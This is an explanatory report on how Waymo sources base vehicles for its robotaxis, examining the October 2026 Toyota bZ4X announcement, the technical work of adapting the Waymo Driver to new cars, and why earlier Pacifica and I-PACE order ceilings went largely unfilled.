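# The Toyota bZ4X and Waymo's other robotaxis: what buying from several carmakers means for its growth

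## What does Waymo make itself, and what does it need a carmaker for?

Waymo is an American company that develops driverless cars and runs a taxi service with them. It began in 2009 as the Google Self-Driving Car Project and belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes the Waymo Driver, a system of sensors, computers and software that replaces the person at the wheel. Carmakers supply the cars. Passengers ride in the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV, and since May 2026 also in the Ojai, an electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely. Waymo is also preparing the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and in October 2026 it added Toyota's electric bZ4X to its plans.

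According to The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list*, Waymo had about 4,000 robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) in August 2026 and sold roughly 500,000 trips a week in more than ten cities. These are Waymo's own numbers, and no outside body has audited them.

The cars drive at Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits of place and conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the limits in California allow every type of road, every speed limit and every hour of the day, but exclude roads with widespread snow or ice and areas outside the permitted map.

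The absence of a driver matters most when something breaks, and much of what Waymo asks of a carmaker follows from the need to handle such failures. A person can still force the wheel round if the power steering fails, but a driverless car has to detect the fault and stop safely without help. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes responses that depend on how serious the fault is. After a lesser fault, the software keeps driving until it can park somewhere suitable, such as a side street, and wait for roadside assistance. After a total failure, lower-level computers apply the brakes.

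### Who does what

The carmaker supplies the base vehicle, which is the car before Waymo's equipment goes in. Waymo designs the Driver but has its own suppliers. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) lists AMD, Nvidia, Samsung and TSMC among its computing partners. Waymo also handles integration, which means fitting, connecting and calibrating the Driver in the car. For the Ojai, it does this in Arizona with the contract manufacturer Magna. Bloomberg News reported in *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides* that the van's platform arrives there without any self-driving or connectivity technology.

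The fleet also needs people to run it every day. Waymo's California filing describes agents who talk to riders, a remote assistance team, an event response team for collisions and other disruptions, and roadside crews who retrieve cars. The remote staff can answer a query from the software about an unusual scene or help it find a way round an obstruction, but they cannot steer the car from a distance.

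The carmaker stays involved after delivery. If it recalls a base vehicle, a Waymo committee decides whether to restrict the robotaxis until a permanent repair is ready, as Webb and colleagues explain. The two companies also have to work together from the start of the project to look for security holes in the base vehicle.

### What a base vehicle has to offer

A carmaker's most easily overlooked contribution is an ordinary, legal, crashworthy car. Apart from 61 low-speed prototypes built in 2014 and 2015, Waymo has relied on established manufacturers for its passenger cars. It buys fully certified vehicles and tries to ensure that its modifications do not make them less safe in a crash. Buying them spares Waymo the years that a developer of driving software would need to learn to make such cars.

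An ordinary car still doesn't have enough backup for its steering and brakes, so Waymo specifies redundant actuators, the devices that physically turn the wheels and work the brakes. If one system fails, a second takes over. Webb and colleagues justify the expense by pointing to the failure rates of the single systems on the market, which Waymo considered too high for a car with no driver. Waymo sets requirements for how the actuators perform both in normal use and with a fault present, and tests both on closed courses.

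The power supply needs a backup too, since a second steering motor can't work if its circuit has failed. In 2020 Waymo was upgrading the electrical supply, data networks and cooling of its base vehicles. The Driver's computers produce a lot of heat in a confined space, so Waymo now connects them directly to the car's liquid cooling to maintain their performance in a Phoenix summer. A carmaker therefore has to leave enough capacity in the cooling circuit for computers that its ordinary cars don't have.

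Software must also be able to operate electronically whatever a driver would operate by hand. That includes the steering, brakes, accelerator and gear selection, as well as other functions described in the California filing. The system unlocks the doors when the rider arrives, turns on the cabin lights at pickup and drop-off, detects unbuckled seat belts, and sounds the horn when a rider who can't find the car asks for it in the app. The body also has to carry the sensors. Both the I-PACE and the Ojai have a large roof assembly and further units on the front fenders. These need firm mountings, power and data connections, and some means of cleaning.

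Doors left ajar have been surprisingly expensive, because the car cannot continue until someone shuts them. Euronews (2026) described a pilot programme in Atlanta in which DoorDash delivery drivers receive an alert about an open door nearby and go to close it. In Los Angeles, according to Fortune (2026), people who closed doors through a towing app reported earning as much as $24 a door. Waymo and DoorDash said that future vehicles should have automated doors. Hyundai had already agreed to supply them. When Waymo (2024) announced the partnership in October 2024, it said that the Ioniq 5 would arrive with "redundant hardware and power doors".

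That agreement is part of a gradual shift of work to the carmaker's own factory. In 2020 Waymo already specified redundant actuators to its suppliers, but it treated much of the electrical and cooling work as an addition to a finished car. By February 2026 it was describing base vehicles that carmakers make "Waymo Driver ready" (Waymo, 2026). This makes sense for large numbers of cars, because installing a second steering system on a production line is cheaper than opening up a complete car to add one. It also limits the possible suppliers to carmakers willing to alter a production model, and keep making the altered version, for a single customer.

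### The fifth and sixth generations

Two generations of the Waymo Driver are in service. The I-PACE carries the fifth, and the Ojai was the first car to carry the sixth. Both combine cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras supply colour and detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Lidar measures the distance and shape of objects by bouncing laser light off them, even in darkness. Radar uses radio waves to measure speed directly and works better in rain, fog and snow. The three overlap so that the system still has information about each side of the car if a camera there gets dirty.

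Waymo (2020) said the fifth generation had a long-range lidar with an all-round view, four short-range lidars around the sides of the car, and several sets of cameras, including some for seeing past a truck ahead to check whether overtaking is safe. It said the sensors cost half as much as those of the previous generation.

The sixth generation has fewer cameras and lidars than the fifth. In the August post presenting it, Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and external microphones that pick up sirens, and gave the system's range as up to 500 metres. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, which draws on the electric-car site Electrek, gives the fifth generation 29 cameras and 5 lidars. The camera counts agree with Waymo's statement that it uses less than half as many cameras as before.

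Better components made the reduction possible. The new cameras have 17-megapixel sensors, and Waymo would need more cameras to cover the same surroundings with the 5- or 8-megapixel alternatives it mentions. Custom chips took over processing that had needed several separate pieces of hardware. Lidar and radar parts also became cheaper across the industry, partly because carmakers have begun to put lidar in cars for private buyers.

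Waymo also changed the computer. In 2020 its cars had a main computer and a backup that could bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. Waymo now describes two "independent engines" that normally share the work as one unit. If one develops a fault, the other takes over.

The cost of all this is less certain. Electrek reported a target of under $20,000 for the hardware of each unit. Waymo promises lower costs in its two detailed posts on the sixth generation but gives no figure. Even if Waymo meets the target, it must also pay for the base vehicle and the labour of integration.

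### Moving the system to another car

Waymo designed its sixth-generation driving system for several vehicles. In its February 2026 post, it says it can "reconfigure our sensors and generalize our AI" to suit each one, and names the Ojai and the Ioniq 5 as examples. How useful each additional carmaker can be depends on how much work that adaptation takes.

Fitting the system to a new car starts with positioning the sensors. Each type has a different field of view, and Waymo (2020) explained in a post on the design of the fifth generation that it has to arrange the sensors and their housings so that they do not block one another. The shape of the car matters as much, because a sensor on the roof of a tall van has a different view past the edges of the body, and therefore different blind spots close to it, than the same sensor on a low crossover. Waymo works out a new layout with the carmaker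 for each vehicle. It can reuse the sensors themselves because it designed the fifth-generation hardware to fit in several places on a vehicle. Many of the performance requirements also stay the same. For example, driving at motorway speed requires a longer view ahead than driving in a residential street, whichever car is used.

The next step is calibration, which means measuring exactly where each sensor sits and which way it points, so that the software can match a lidar distance to the right part of a camera image. The effect of a small error in direction grows with distance. A camera that points half a degree to one side misplaces an object 50 metres away by more than 40 centimetres. Engineers can reuse the procedure from model to model, but the sensors' reference positions depend on the car's body, and every car needs its own calibration because no two are exactly alike.

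The software also has to account for how the car moves, because the same command to brake or turn affects vehicles differently depending on their weight, wheelbase and tyres. Webb and colleagues give the example of hard braking, which Waymo performs on a closed course to check that the simulated car slows down in the same way as the real one. A new car model needs new measurements of this kind, or the simulation would not match it.

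Once the simulated car is accurate, Waymo can test its software on scenarios it has already collected. In one type of test, it takes recordings of earlier drives, puts new software in control and simulates what would have happened, including how other road users would have reacted. In another, it puts the software through thousands of emergencies that require immediate braking or steering, and compares the results with those of a model based on human drivers. This library of scenarios is probably the most valuable thing Waymo can carry over from one car to the next. A cyclist swerving in front of an I-PACE in San Francisco is an equally good test for a Hyundai or a Toyota. The transfer is imperfect because the old car's sensors were in different positions and recorded the scene slightly differently than the new car's would have.

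Waymo still needs road testing in addition to simulation. In new places and conditions, it usually starts with manual driving, then moves to automated driving with a trained specialist who can take control, and finally removes the specialist. It does much the same with a new car. The Ojai began driving without a human at the wheel in February 2026, first carrying employees and their guests, then selected members of the public from May. The Ioniq 5 uses the same generation of the Driver, but in July, five months after the Ojai began driverless operation, it still had a specialist on board while Waymo validated it for driverless use (Waymo, 2026).

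The last step is deciding whether the car is safe enough. Waymo supports this decision with a safety case, which *Building a credible case for safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) defines as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that a vehicle can go on public roads without a human driver. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies at each review, including cybersecurity, the predicted rate of collisions, compliance with traffic rules and how often a car gets stranded. Specialists report on each criterion, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a board of senior executives decides. The board can also limit the mileage or release the new version gradually.

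An approval covers one configuration of hardware and software in one specific vehicle platform, for one use such as carrying passengers, so approval of the Ojai does not extend to the Ioniq 5. A new base vehicle can also bring reviews beyond the twelve criteria. Waymo may use data from earlier configurations as evidence where the driving behaviour remains comparable. Experience with older cars should count most for the six criteria that concern driving behaviour alone. The other six also involve what Waymo calls the architectural layer, which includes the base vehicle. Even the driving-behaviour criteria depend partly on the car, because how quickly it can stop affects its ability to avoid a collision.

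Regulators may also need to review a new vehicle. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had to approve the Ojai, and Waymo then sent the Public Utilities Commission a revised passenger safety plan. The description of where and when the cars may drive is identical for the I-PACE and the Ojai. This is encouraging for the idea that one driver can work in many cars, but it doesn't show that the two drive equally well in those conditions.

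There is little direct evidence of how well the software transfers. Waymo wrote in 2024 that experience from its whole fleet, including older hardware, "drastically reduces" the miles it needs to train and validate a new generation. It also expected to reach driverless operation in "about half the time", but did not say half of what. The Ojai made its first driverless trips about eighteen months after that forecast, but it is hard to judge the forecast by those trips because the sensors and the car had both changed at once. The Ioniq 5 is a better guide to how much work another model will take, because only the car is new.

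## What did Toyota and Waymo announce in October 2026?

On 30 October 2026, Toyota and Waymo announced that an adapted version of the bZ4X, Toyota's electric crossover, will join Waymo's fleet. According to their joint press release (Toyota, 2026), testing and validation will begin in Japan in 2027, and the companies plan to take the car to the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in the following years. Toyota will assemble the base vehicle and install Waymo's hardware at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, near Nagoya.

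### The English and Japanese releases

The Japanese version, Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), came out the same day. It isn't a literal translation, and some of the differences affect what to expect in 2027.

| | English release | Japanese release (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | The companies will "begin scaling fleet" in Japan in 2027 | The bZ4X for Waymo's autonomous taxi service will start operating in Japan in 2027 |
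| First operations | "initial operations to test and validate" the cars | Initial operation, including testing and validation |
| Other countries | Deployment "planned for the following years" | Gradual introduction planned over the several years after that |
| The claim to a Japanese first | A milestone in the "expansion" of Japan's first driverless taxi service with mass-produced Japanese cars | A big step towards creating such a service |

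Scaling a fleet means adding cars to a service that already works. The body of the English release describes an earlier stage, in which Toyota and Waymo operate the car to test it. The Japanese wording is a little broader and may make testing only part of the initial operation. The rest might include trips with passengers, but the companies do not promise any. Neither version gives a date for the first paying passenger or for the first trip without a trained specialist in the car. Toyota and Waymo could therefore keep their word in 2027 with a handful of cars that carry only staff.

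Journalists interpreted the plan differently. Furlong (2026), in *Waymo Is Turning Toyota's Electric SUV Into A Driverless Robotaxi*, wrote that the companies would test and validate the cars in Japan in 2027. Pappas (2026), in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ*, expected the driverless fleet to start operating there that year. According to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, Toyota itself would begin operating fully autonomous taxis. Furlong's reading is the safest, because Waymo introduces any new car with specialists on board first. Both releases also describe the taxi service as Waymo's and Toyota as the cars' supplier.

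The companies claim a first for Japan only among services with "high-volume, domestically manufactured vehicles". Waymo had already announced in September, in *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*, that it intended to carry the public in Tokyo in 2027, but it did not name the car. It may well start with the Jaguar I-PACE, which it was testing in the city in spring 2026, according to the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo’s First Toyota Market?*. If it does, the Toyota could be first only among robotaxis made in Japan. "High-volume" means that the bZ4X is a mass-produced model and does not indicate how many Waymo will buy. The Japanese release uses *ryōsansha*, the ordinary word for a mass-produced car.

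The companies say they "will" begin operations in Japan and build the cars at Takaoka, but they describe deployment abroad only as "planned" and say they will "continue to explore" possibilities for privately owned cars. They mention no order or supply contract, and the only agreement they refer to is the preliminary one of April 2025. A contract may well exist, because Toyota would be unlikely to prepare a plant for this work without one, but no terms are public.

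### The car

Most of the changes the companies describe make up for the absence of a driver. The automatic doors are probably the most useful. The Japanese term means that they both open and close by themselves, so a passenger who walks away without shutting the door should no longer be able to strand the car. A power liftgate does the same for the luggage compartment, which passengers can also leave open. The companies also mention ambient lighting and generous rear legroom. They present the car as more accessible, but neither release mentions a ramp or a space for a wheelchair.

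According to Pappas, the car has sensors on its roof, both bumpers, the front fenders, the tailgate and the spoiler. Toyota otherwise kept the standard car's exterior, in plain white with Waymo's name on the doors. This should keep the factory work manageable, since Toyota can keep using the same body panels and add mountings for the sensors. It also suggests that the automatic doors are the standard hinged ones with motors added. A hinged door that opens by itself needs a way to detect a cyclist or a wall beside the car, and the companies have not explained how theirs will do this.

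They also haven't said which generation of the Waymo Driver the car will carry, though it is most likely the sixth, which Waymo designed for several vehicles. They don't mention backup systems for the steering, brakes or power supply either. The car would need these to meet the requirements Waymo sets for its other base vehicles, so Toyota has presumably made larger changes under the bodywork than those it advertised.

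Battery and range figures are available only for the standard car. Pappas reports a battery of 74.7 kilowatt-hours, which agrees with the 74.69 kilowatt-hours Toyota gives for the bZ4X Touring, a roomier sister model sold in Japan. He also reports a range of up to 314 miles (505 km) on WLTP, the test cycle European regulators use, and 252 miles (406 km) by the US Environmental Protection Agency's method. The range figures are less certain because he doesn't say which version of the car each one describes. Toyota sells the model with one or two motors, so the two figures may be for different versions.

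The robotaxi will probably have a shorter range than an equivalent private bZ4X, because its sensors add air resistance and its computers use electricity even when the car is standing still. Toyota and Waymo have not published how much power this equipment uses or the size of the robotaxi's battery. If the equipment drew a steady 2 kilowatts, for example, it would use 20 kilowatt-hours in ten hours of service, more than a quarter of the standard battery. For a taxi that works most of the day, power consumption and battery size matter more than the official range, because they determine how often it has to leave service to charge.

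### Fitting Waymo's hardware at the carmaker's plant

Toyota will build the base vehicle and install Waymo's hardware "under one roof", according to the English release. This appears to be a first for Waymo, although neither company claims it as one. Pappas writes that Waymo's existing vehicles typically get their sensors and computers after leaving the carmaker's factory. For example, Waymo and Magna install the Ojai's hardware in Arizona. His wording allows for exceptions, but Waymo's early low-speed prototypes would not be one, because no established carmaker supplied them.

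The closest precedent is the Ioniq 5, which Hyundai agreed to supply with redundant hardware and power doors, but those are parts of the base vehicle. At Takaoka, the sensors and computers will also be installed, so a car could leave the plant nearly ready for Waymo to test.

If Waymo fitted its equipment in Arizona, a bZ4X for Japan, the first market, would have to cross the Pacific twice. Fitting it at Takaoka means only the equipment has to travel. Assembly workers can also lay cables and coolant pipes before the seats and trim go in. But when Waymo changes its hardware, Toyota may now have to change its production process to match.

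The size of the gain depends on details that the companies left out. "Under one roof" could mean that workers fit the sensors on the main assembly line, or that finished cars go to a separate workshop in the same plant. A separate workshop would limit the number of robotaxis, however many ordinary bZ4Xs the line can produce. The releases also don't make clear whether Waymo's engineers will work at the plant, or who will calibrate the sensors on each car. Where the English release has "integrating", the Japanese one has a word that means installing or mounting the hardware, which is a narrower task. Some of the calibration and checking might therefore take place elsewhere.

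### From a "new platform" to an adapted production car

Toyota and Waymo first made their plans public in April 2025, when they reached a preliminary agreement to explore working together. According to Toyota (2025), they aimed to "develop a new autonomous vehicle platform". Toyota cautiously described the partnership as "potential" and left its scope open to further talks. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, was a little more definite and spoke of bringing Toyota's vehicles into Waymo's taxi fleet.

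In the car industry, a platform usually means the floor, suspension and other underlying parts that several models share. A "new autonomous vehicle platform" could therefore have meant a vehicle Toyota designed from the start to drive itself. Automotive News Europe interpreted it roughly that way, writing that another dedicated platform for automated vehicles appeared to be on the way. Toyota already had one, the e-Palette, which the American robotaxi company May Mobility had started using in a project in Japan.

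Little more emerged for almost a year, until Waymo held an event for the motoring press in Tokyo on 27 March 2026. The newsletter Road to Autonomy quotes Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, as saying at the event that the company planned to collaborate with Toyota in Japan, and that the two were "exploring together" how they could develop self-driving cars. The newsletter concluded that exploration was over and that the companies were now developing a new platform together. Panigrahi's words alone don't support that conclusion, since he said the companies were exploring. In its own account of the event, Waymo named the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO as its partners for the Tokyo taxi service and left Toyota out.

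Even so, the newsletter was probably right that practical work had begun. Seven months later Toyota presented a car with automatic doors and a full set of sensor positions, and named the plant that would make it. Panigrahi may not have been free to say more in March. The newsletter also guessed correctly that Japan would be the first market for Toyota's robotaxi.

The vehicle, however, was an existing model. According to Pappas, the standard bZ4X uses e-TNGA, a platform that Toyota developed for ordinary electric cars. In the October release, the companies say they are building on their 2025 agreement, but they do not use the phrase "new autonomous vehicle platform". Perhaps they had the bZ4X in mind all along and used "platform" loosely to mean a base vehicle with Waymo's equipment. They may instead have considered a purpose-built vehicle and then dropped or postponed it. Neither company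 has explained the change of wording.

Adapting a production car saves time. The October announcement came eighteen months after the preliminary agreement, while carmakers generally need several years to develop a new vehicle from scratch. The bZ4X already has a factory, parts suppliers and mechanics who know how to repair it. But Waymo has to accept a cabin that Toyota designed for a private owner who drives.

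### Privately owned Toyotas

Since April 2025 the companies have also discussed using Waymo's technology in cars that Toyota sells to private buyers, but these talks have produced much less than the robotaxi plan. In the preliminary agreement, the companies said they would explore how to improve the next generation of private cars with Waymo's technology and Toyota's knowledge of vehicles. They also went further and said that Waymo "will now begin to incorporate aspects of its technology" for such cars. In October 2026 they said only that they would "continue to explore" the subject, and they named no model, date or level of automation.

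The level of automation matters because the 2025 agreement covered both driver assistance and automated driving. Toyota already sells a package of assistance features called Toyota Safety Sense. If Waymo's technology went into a better version of that package, the owner would still have to supervise the car, so it would have little in common with a robotaxi. A private car that drives itself at Level 4 would be harder to offer, because an owner might neglect the sensors and would want to drive anywhere, while a robotaxi company can clean and recalibrate its sensors at a depot and keep its cars inside a mapped area. Pappas writes that the companies are "actively researching" ways to put Waymo's technology into private Toyotas, which is somewhat stronger than the companies' own wording.

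Toyota and Waymo have not closely defined the role of Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software subsidiary, in their collaboration. In 2025 Toyota called it a "strategic enabler" that would contribute software expertise. In *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025), Woven said it expected to play a "key enabling role" and pointed to its experience of adapting new technology for mass production, which would be relevant to a robotaxi built on a production line. In October 2026 the companies said of Woven's role only that they would explore with it how data and lessons from Waymo's driving could make roads safer for other people. They did not connect Woven with the bZ4X.

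The English and Japanese releases also differ on the work with Woven. In the English release, the companies describe it as an additional set of initiatives supporting a shared safety goal. In the Japanese release, they describe it as preparation for future collaboration, immediately after discussing private cars. A Japanese reader could therefore reasonably conclude, with more reason than an English reader, that Woven is helping to prepare for the use of Waymo's technology in Toyota's private models. In both releases the companies promise only to explore, so it is too early to count private cars as a second source of business for Waymo.

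### What the companies did not disclose

The companies did not say how many cars Toyota will build for Waymo, either in total or per year, and this is the most important number missing from the announcement. "Scaling" could mean dozens of cars or thousands. Waymo's September plan for Tokyo calls for around 100 vehicles but does not name the car. A large car plant could build that many with little change to its output, so the choice of Takaoka is weak evidence of a large order.

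Toyota and Waymo have also not given a price for the base vehicle or the complete robotaxi. Because Toyota will install equipment that Waymo designed, the cost of a finished car depends on how the two companies split the bill for parts, labour and factory changes. It is also unclear whether Waymo will own the cars or another company will buy them and run them on Waymo's software.

The companies did not say whether the arrangement is exclusive. Waymo remains free to use other carmakers, since it is still preparing the Ioniq 5. Toyota has also worked with several developers at once. According to Automotive News Europe, it had backed May Mobility, the Chinese robotaxi developer Pony.ai and the self-driving truck company Aurora by 2025, and May Mobility was carrying passengers in Toyota's Sienna minivan. A promise to work only with Waymo would conflict with those relationships, but Toyota could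 still agree, for example, not to supply this version of the bZ4X to any other robotaxi company.

Toyota and Waymo have not named a city for the cars, even in Japan. According to News On Japan, Toyota said the companies had yet to decide where the cars would operate and would consider the areas and operating conditions in the coming months. Tokyo is the likely choice because Waymo already has partners and test cars there, but testing could also start nearer the factory.

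The largest omission is the United States. Neither release names it as a destination, and Pappas leaves open whether the Toyota will replace the I-PACE there. Toyota does sell the standard car in the country, under the name bZ. Taken literally, the companies' phrase "other Waymo-serviced markets" fits the United States best, because all 15 cities in which Waymo counted its commercial driverless trips in September 2026 were American. But the companies may equally have meant countries that Waymo has yet to enter. If the bZ4X stays out of the United States, it can help Waymo abroad but won't directly enlarge the fleet in the cities where the company now earns its fares.

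## Which cars did Waymo use before, and how many of those it planned to buy arrived?

Waymo's first self-driving cars were Toyotas. When Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, its engineers added their own software and hardware to the Toyota Prius, a hybrid hatchback. According to Waymo, they aimed to drive ten 100-mile routes without interruption, and within months their cars had covered more miles autonomously than any before them.

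The Lexus RX 450h, an SUV from Toyota's luxury brand, followed in 2012. X, the Alphabet research division that housed the project until 2016, let a few Google employees commute in the test cars. The employees enjoyed it, but the team learned that people could not reasonably be expected to pay attention for a whole journey and take over at short notice. The team therefore gave up on a system that relied on a backup driver and began work on a fully self-driving car.

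That work produced the Firefly, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Google designed it in California and had a small number built by hand in Michigan. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in one. Waymo says in *From post-it note to prototype* (2017) that it always meant the Firefly for experiments and never for mass production. Its engineers learned from the car where to put the sensors and what controls a passenger needs, but it could not exceed 25 mph (40 km/h). Waymo retired the Fireflies in June 2017 and sent several to museums. From then on it wanted mass-produced cars, to reach more people sooner.

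### The Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid

The first of these was a plug-in hybrid minivan from Fiat Chrysler, now part of the carmaker Stellantis. The two companies began working together in May 2016, and Waymo presented the first 100 vans that December (Korosec, 2016, *Alphabet's Waymo Reveals Its Self-Driving Minivans*). Waymo had 600 of the vans by mid-2017 and opened its commercial taxi service near Phoenix with them in 2018.

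In January 2018 Fiat Chrysler agreed to supply "thousands" more vans, and on 31 May the companies raised the figure again. Stellantis' *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018), the original press release, describes an agreement to add "up to 62,000" vans to the fleet, with deliveries starting in late 2018. It gives no price, minimum quantity or final delivery date. Korosec (2018) reported for Fortune, in *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans*, that Waymo would not say when the order would be complete.

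Other journalists soon dropped the "up to". Digital Trends' *Waymo orders a huge number of self-driving cars for robot taxi services* reported a deal for 62,000 minivans, and five years later Hawkins, in *Waymo retires its Chrysler Pacifica minivans*, still described it as a deal to buy that many. He also reported that fewer than 1,000 vans received Waymo's equipment. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 before the May announcement, so fewer than 400 can have arrived after it, which is short of even the "thousands" announced in January.

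Waymo withdrew the Pacifica from its taxi service in April 2023. Its main reasons, given in *Paving the way toward a fully electric ride-hailing fleet* (2023), were that the fleet would become fully electric and that a single model would be easier to support. Hawkins also cites a 2021 California law that requires self-driving cars to be electric by 2030. Waymo retired the van's older generation of the Waymo Driver at the same time. It kept a handful of the vans for historical purposes and had the rest recycled. Waymo could also retire the I-PACE as the sixth-generation system spreads.

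### The Jaguar I-PACE

Waymo had announced its next car, the electric Jaguar I-PACE, two months before the announcement of the 62,000 vans. In March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said that "up to 20,000" I-PACEs would be built for Waymo in the first two years of production. It said the cars would join the driverless fleet from 2020 and could serve a million trips a day. This release has no purchase terms either.

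Waymo (2018) imagined passengers taking a minivan to a baseball game and an I-PACE home after a night out, so it was already thinking of a fleet with different cars for different trips. It also praised the Jaguar's "big, fast-charge battery" because it would let the car drive all day. Private owners were less impressed with the range, which according to Autocar's *Goodbye Jaguar I-Pace* was realistically roughly 200 miles, about 70% of the 292 miles (470 km) originally quoted.

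The best evidence of how many I-PACEs Waymo has used comes from the recall reports it files with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A driving-system recall is often just a software update or a new limit on where the cars may go, but Waymo has to state how many vehicles it affects. A June 2026 report covers 3,871 vehicles produced up to 19 May with the fifth-generation system, which the I-PACE uses. It includes only vehicles that can drive on freeways without a human driver, so the full number may be slightly higher. In August, 凤凰网's *美国人可以坐上中国电动车了！极氪制造 还是无人驾驶* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Electrek, put the I-PACE fleet at about 3,700. Crashed or retired cars might explain the difference, or the lower figure may be rounded or older.

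| | Chrysler Pacifica Hybrid | Jaguar I-PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2018 | March 2018 |
| Maximum | 62,000, on top of 600 already delivered | 20,000 |
| Timetable | Deliveries from late 2018, no end date | First two years of production, with service from 2020 |
| Equipped for Waymo's fleet | Fewer than 1,000, including the first 600 | About 3,900 by May 2026 |
| Share of the maximum | Under 1% | About 19% |

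The two maximums add up to 82,000 cars, some twenty times the whole fleet Waymo had in August 2026.

### Why so few arrived

Neither release shows that Waymo placed a firm order for the maximum. "Up to" sets only a ceiling, and without a published minimum, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo committed to buying any vehicles. The contracts may have contained unpublished minimums. If so, they were probably low, because Waymo stopped at a tiny fraction of the vans and moved on to other cars.

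Waymo seems to have wanted so few cars mainly because its technology took longer to spread than it had expected. It would have had almost nowhere to use tens of thousands of them. In the spring of 2018 it had not yet opened a commercial service anywhere. It opened driverless rides to everyone in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, but to members of the public in San Francisco only in 2022, at first through a waiting list. The earliest production date in the 2026 recall reports for the fifth-generation system is March 2022, about two years after the I-PACE was supposed to join the driverless fleet.

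In early 2022, Waymo had more cars than it was using. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Pacifica Hybrids Are Going Away In Favor Of An All-EV Fleet*, citing TechCrunch, reports that it had about 700 vehicles in California and Arizona and that a significant portion were not in active use, which is strong evidence against a shortage of cars at that time. Idle cars are expensive for Waymo in particular because it buys its fleet. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles of both current generations, Waymo states that it owns all of them.

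The forecast of a million daily trips was also optimistic about how much each car would be used, since 20,000 cars would have to average 50 trips a day. In August 2026, Waymo sold about 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 robotaxis, or roughly 18 per car per day. At that rate, 20,000 cars would provide about 360,000 trips a day. Fortune (2024) put the total at 50,000 rides a week in May 2024, less than 1% of the number Waymo had once hoped for.

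Weak demand is a less convincing explanation. Waymo kept waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles until 2024. It may have done so out of caution, to limit how quickly a new service grew, but it would hardly have needed the lists if too few people wanted to ride. There is less evidence of strong demand in the Phoenix suburbs, where most of the Pacificas operated, and a larger fleet there might have struggled to find passengers.

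The carmakers don't seem to have held Waymo back either, at least at first. Hawkins writes that Fiat Chrysler "never ended up delivering the full order", but the reason may have been that Waymo no longer wanted all the vans. He says that Waymo moved its attention to the I-PACE, and nothing suggests that it was pressing for more Pacificas. An order for 20,000 cars in two years would have been big for Jaguar, since worldwide I-PACE sales peaked at just over 17,000 in 2019, according to InsideEVs. Even so, the factory in Graz, Austria, where the contract manufacturer Magna Steyr built the car, probably had room. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that it made 168,822 vehicles of all kinds in 2019 and only 112,217 in 2022. It is less clear whether Magna Steyr could have obtained enough batteries and other parts for thousands of extra I-PACEs.

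### The end of I-PACE production

By 2024 Waymo's service was growing quickly, but its only current passenger car was about to go out of production. In July Jaguar told Top Gear (2024) that production of the I-PACE and another model built in Graz would end that December. Jaguar was dropping nearly all its models to become a more expensive, electric brand with lower sales, and the I-PACE had not sold well enough to be kept. Autocar attributes the weak sales to the car's high price, regular software glitches, disappointing range and cheaper competitors. None of the reasons given involves Waymo, which took a few thousand cars over several years and so had little power to keep the model in production.

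Waymo prepared for the end of I-PACE production by stockpiling the cars. *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (Waymo, May 2025) reports that the company had received its final delivery from Jaguar earlier that year. Waymo had more than 1,500 vehicles in service and would equip over 2,000 more I-PACEs by the end of 2026 at the Arizona plant it shares with Magna. Those cars did enter service. A December 2025 recall report covers 3,067 fifth-generation vehicles, and by May 2026 the number had reached 3,871. The stockpile let Waymo keep expanding its fleet for almost a year and a half after Jaguar stopped making the car.

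These official counts are more reliable than many figures in the press. S&P Global's *Hyundai to supply Waymo with 50,000 Ioniq 5 autonomous vehicles by 2028*, for example, put the fleet at about 2,500 in 2026, several hundred fewer than the December recall covered. But the article is right that Waymo had to find other suppliers to keep growing once production of the Jaguar I-PACE had ended.

A discontinued car also becomes harder to maintain. Jaguar said it would continue to service its old models, and it still has to deal with safety defects. Jaguar Land Rover's *High Voltage (HV) Battery Pack Assembly Thermal Overload* (2026) announces a recall of certain 2021 model-year I-PACEs in the United States and Canada. But over time, suppliers have less reason to make parts for a model with only about 70,000 cars worldwide. A robotaxi also wears out its seats, suspension and battery much faster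 than a private car does. Waymo can take parts from cars it has retired, but it then gives up the chance to repair those cars.

Crashes are a bigger problem, because Waymo cannot order a new I-PACE to replace one that is beyond repair. Used I-PACEs are plentiful, but private cars would lack the extra steering and braking hardware that Waymo specifies, and adding it to a few of them would make little sense. The I-PACE fleet will therefore shrink once Waymo has equipped the last of those it has in stock.

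In *A second life for EV batteries, clean energy for communities* (2026), Waymo announced that B2U Storage Solutions would use its retired batteries to store electricity for local grids. Nearly all of Waymo's electric cars so far have been I-PACEs, so most of the first batteries will presumably come from them. Waymo may fit new batteries to some cars and scrap others. Electrek describes the Ojai as the replacement for an ageing Jaguar fleet that costs far more to run, which suggests that Waymo has little incentive to keep the oldest I-PACEs running for long.

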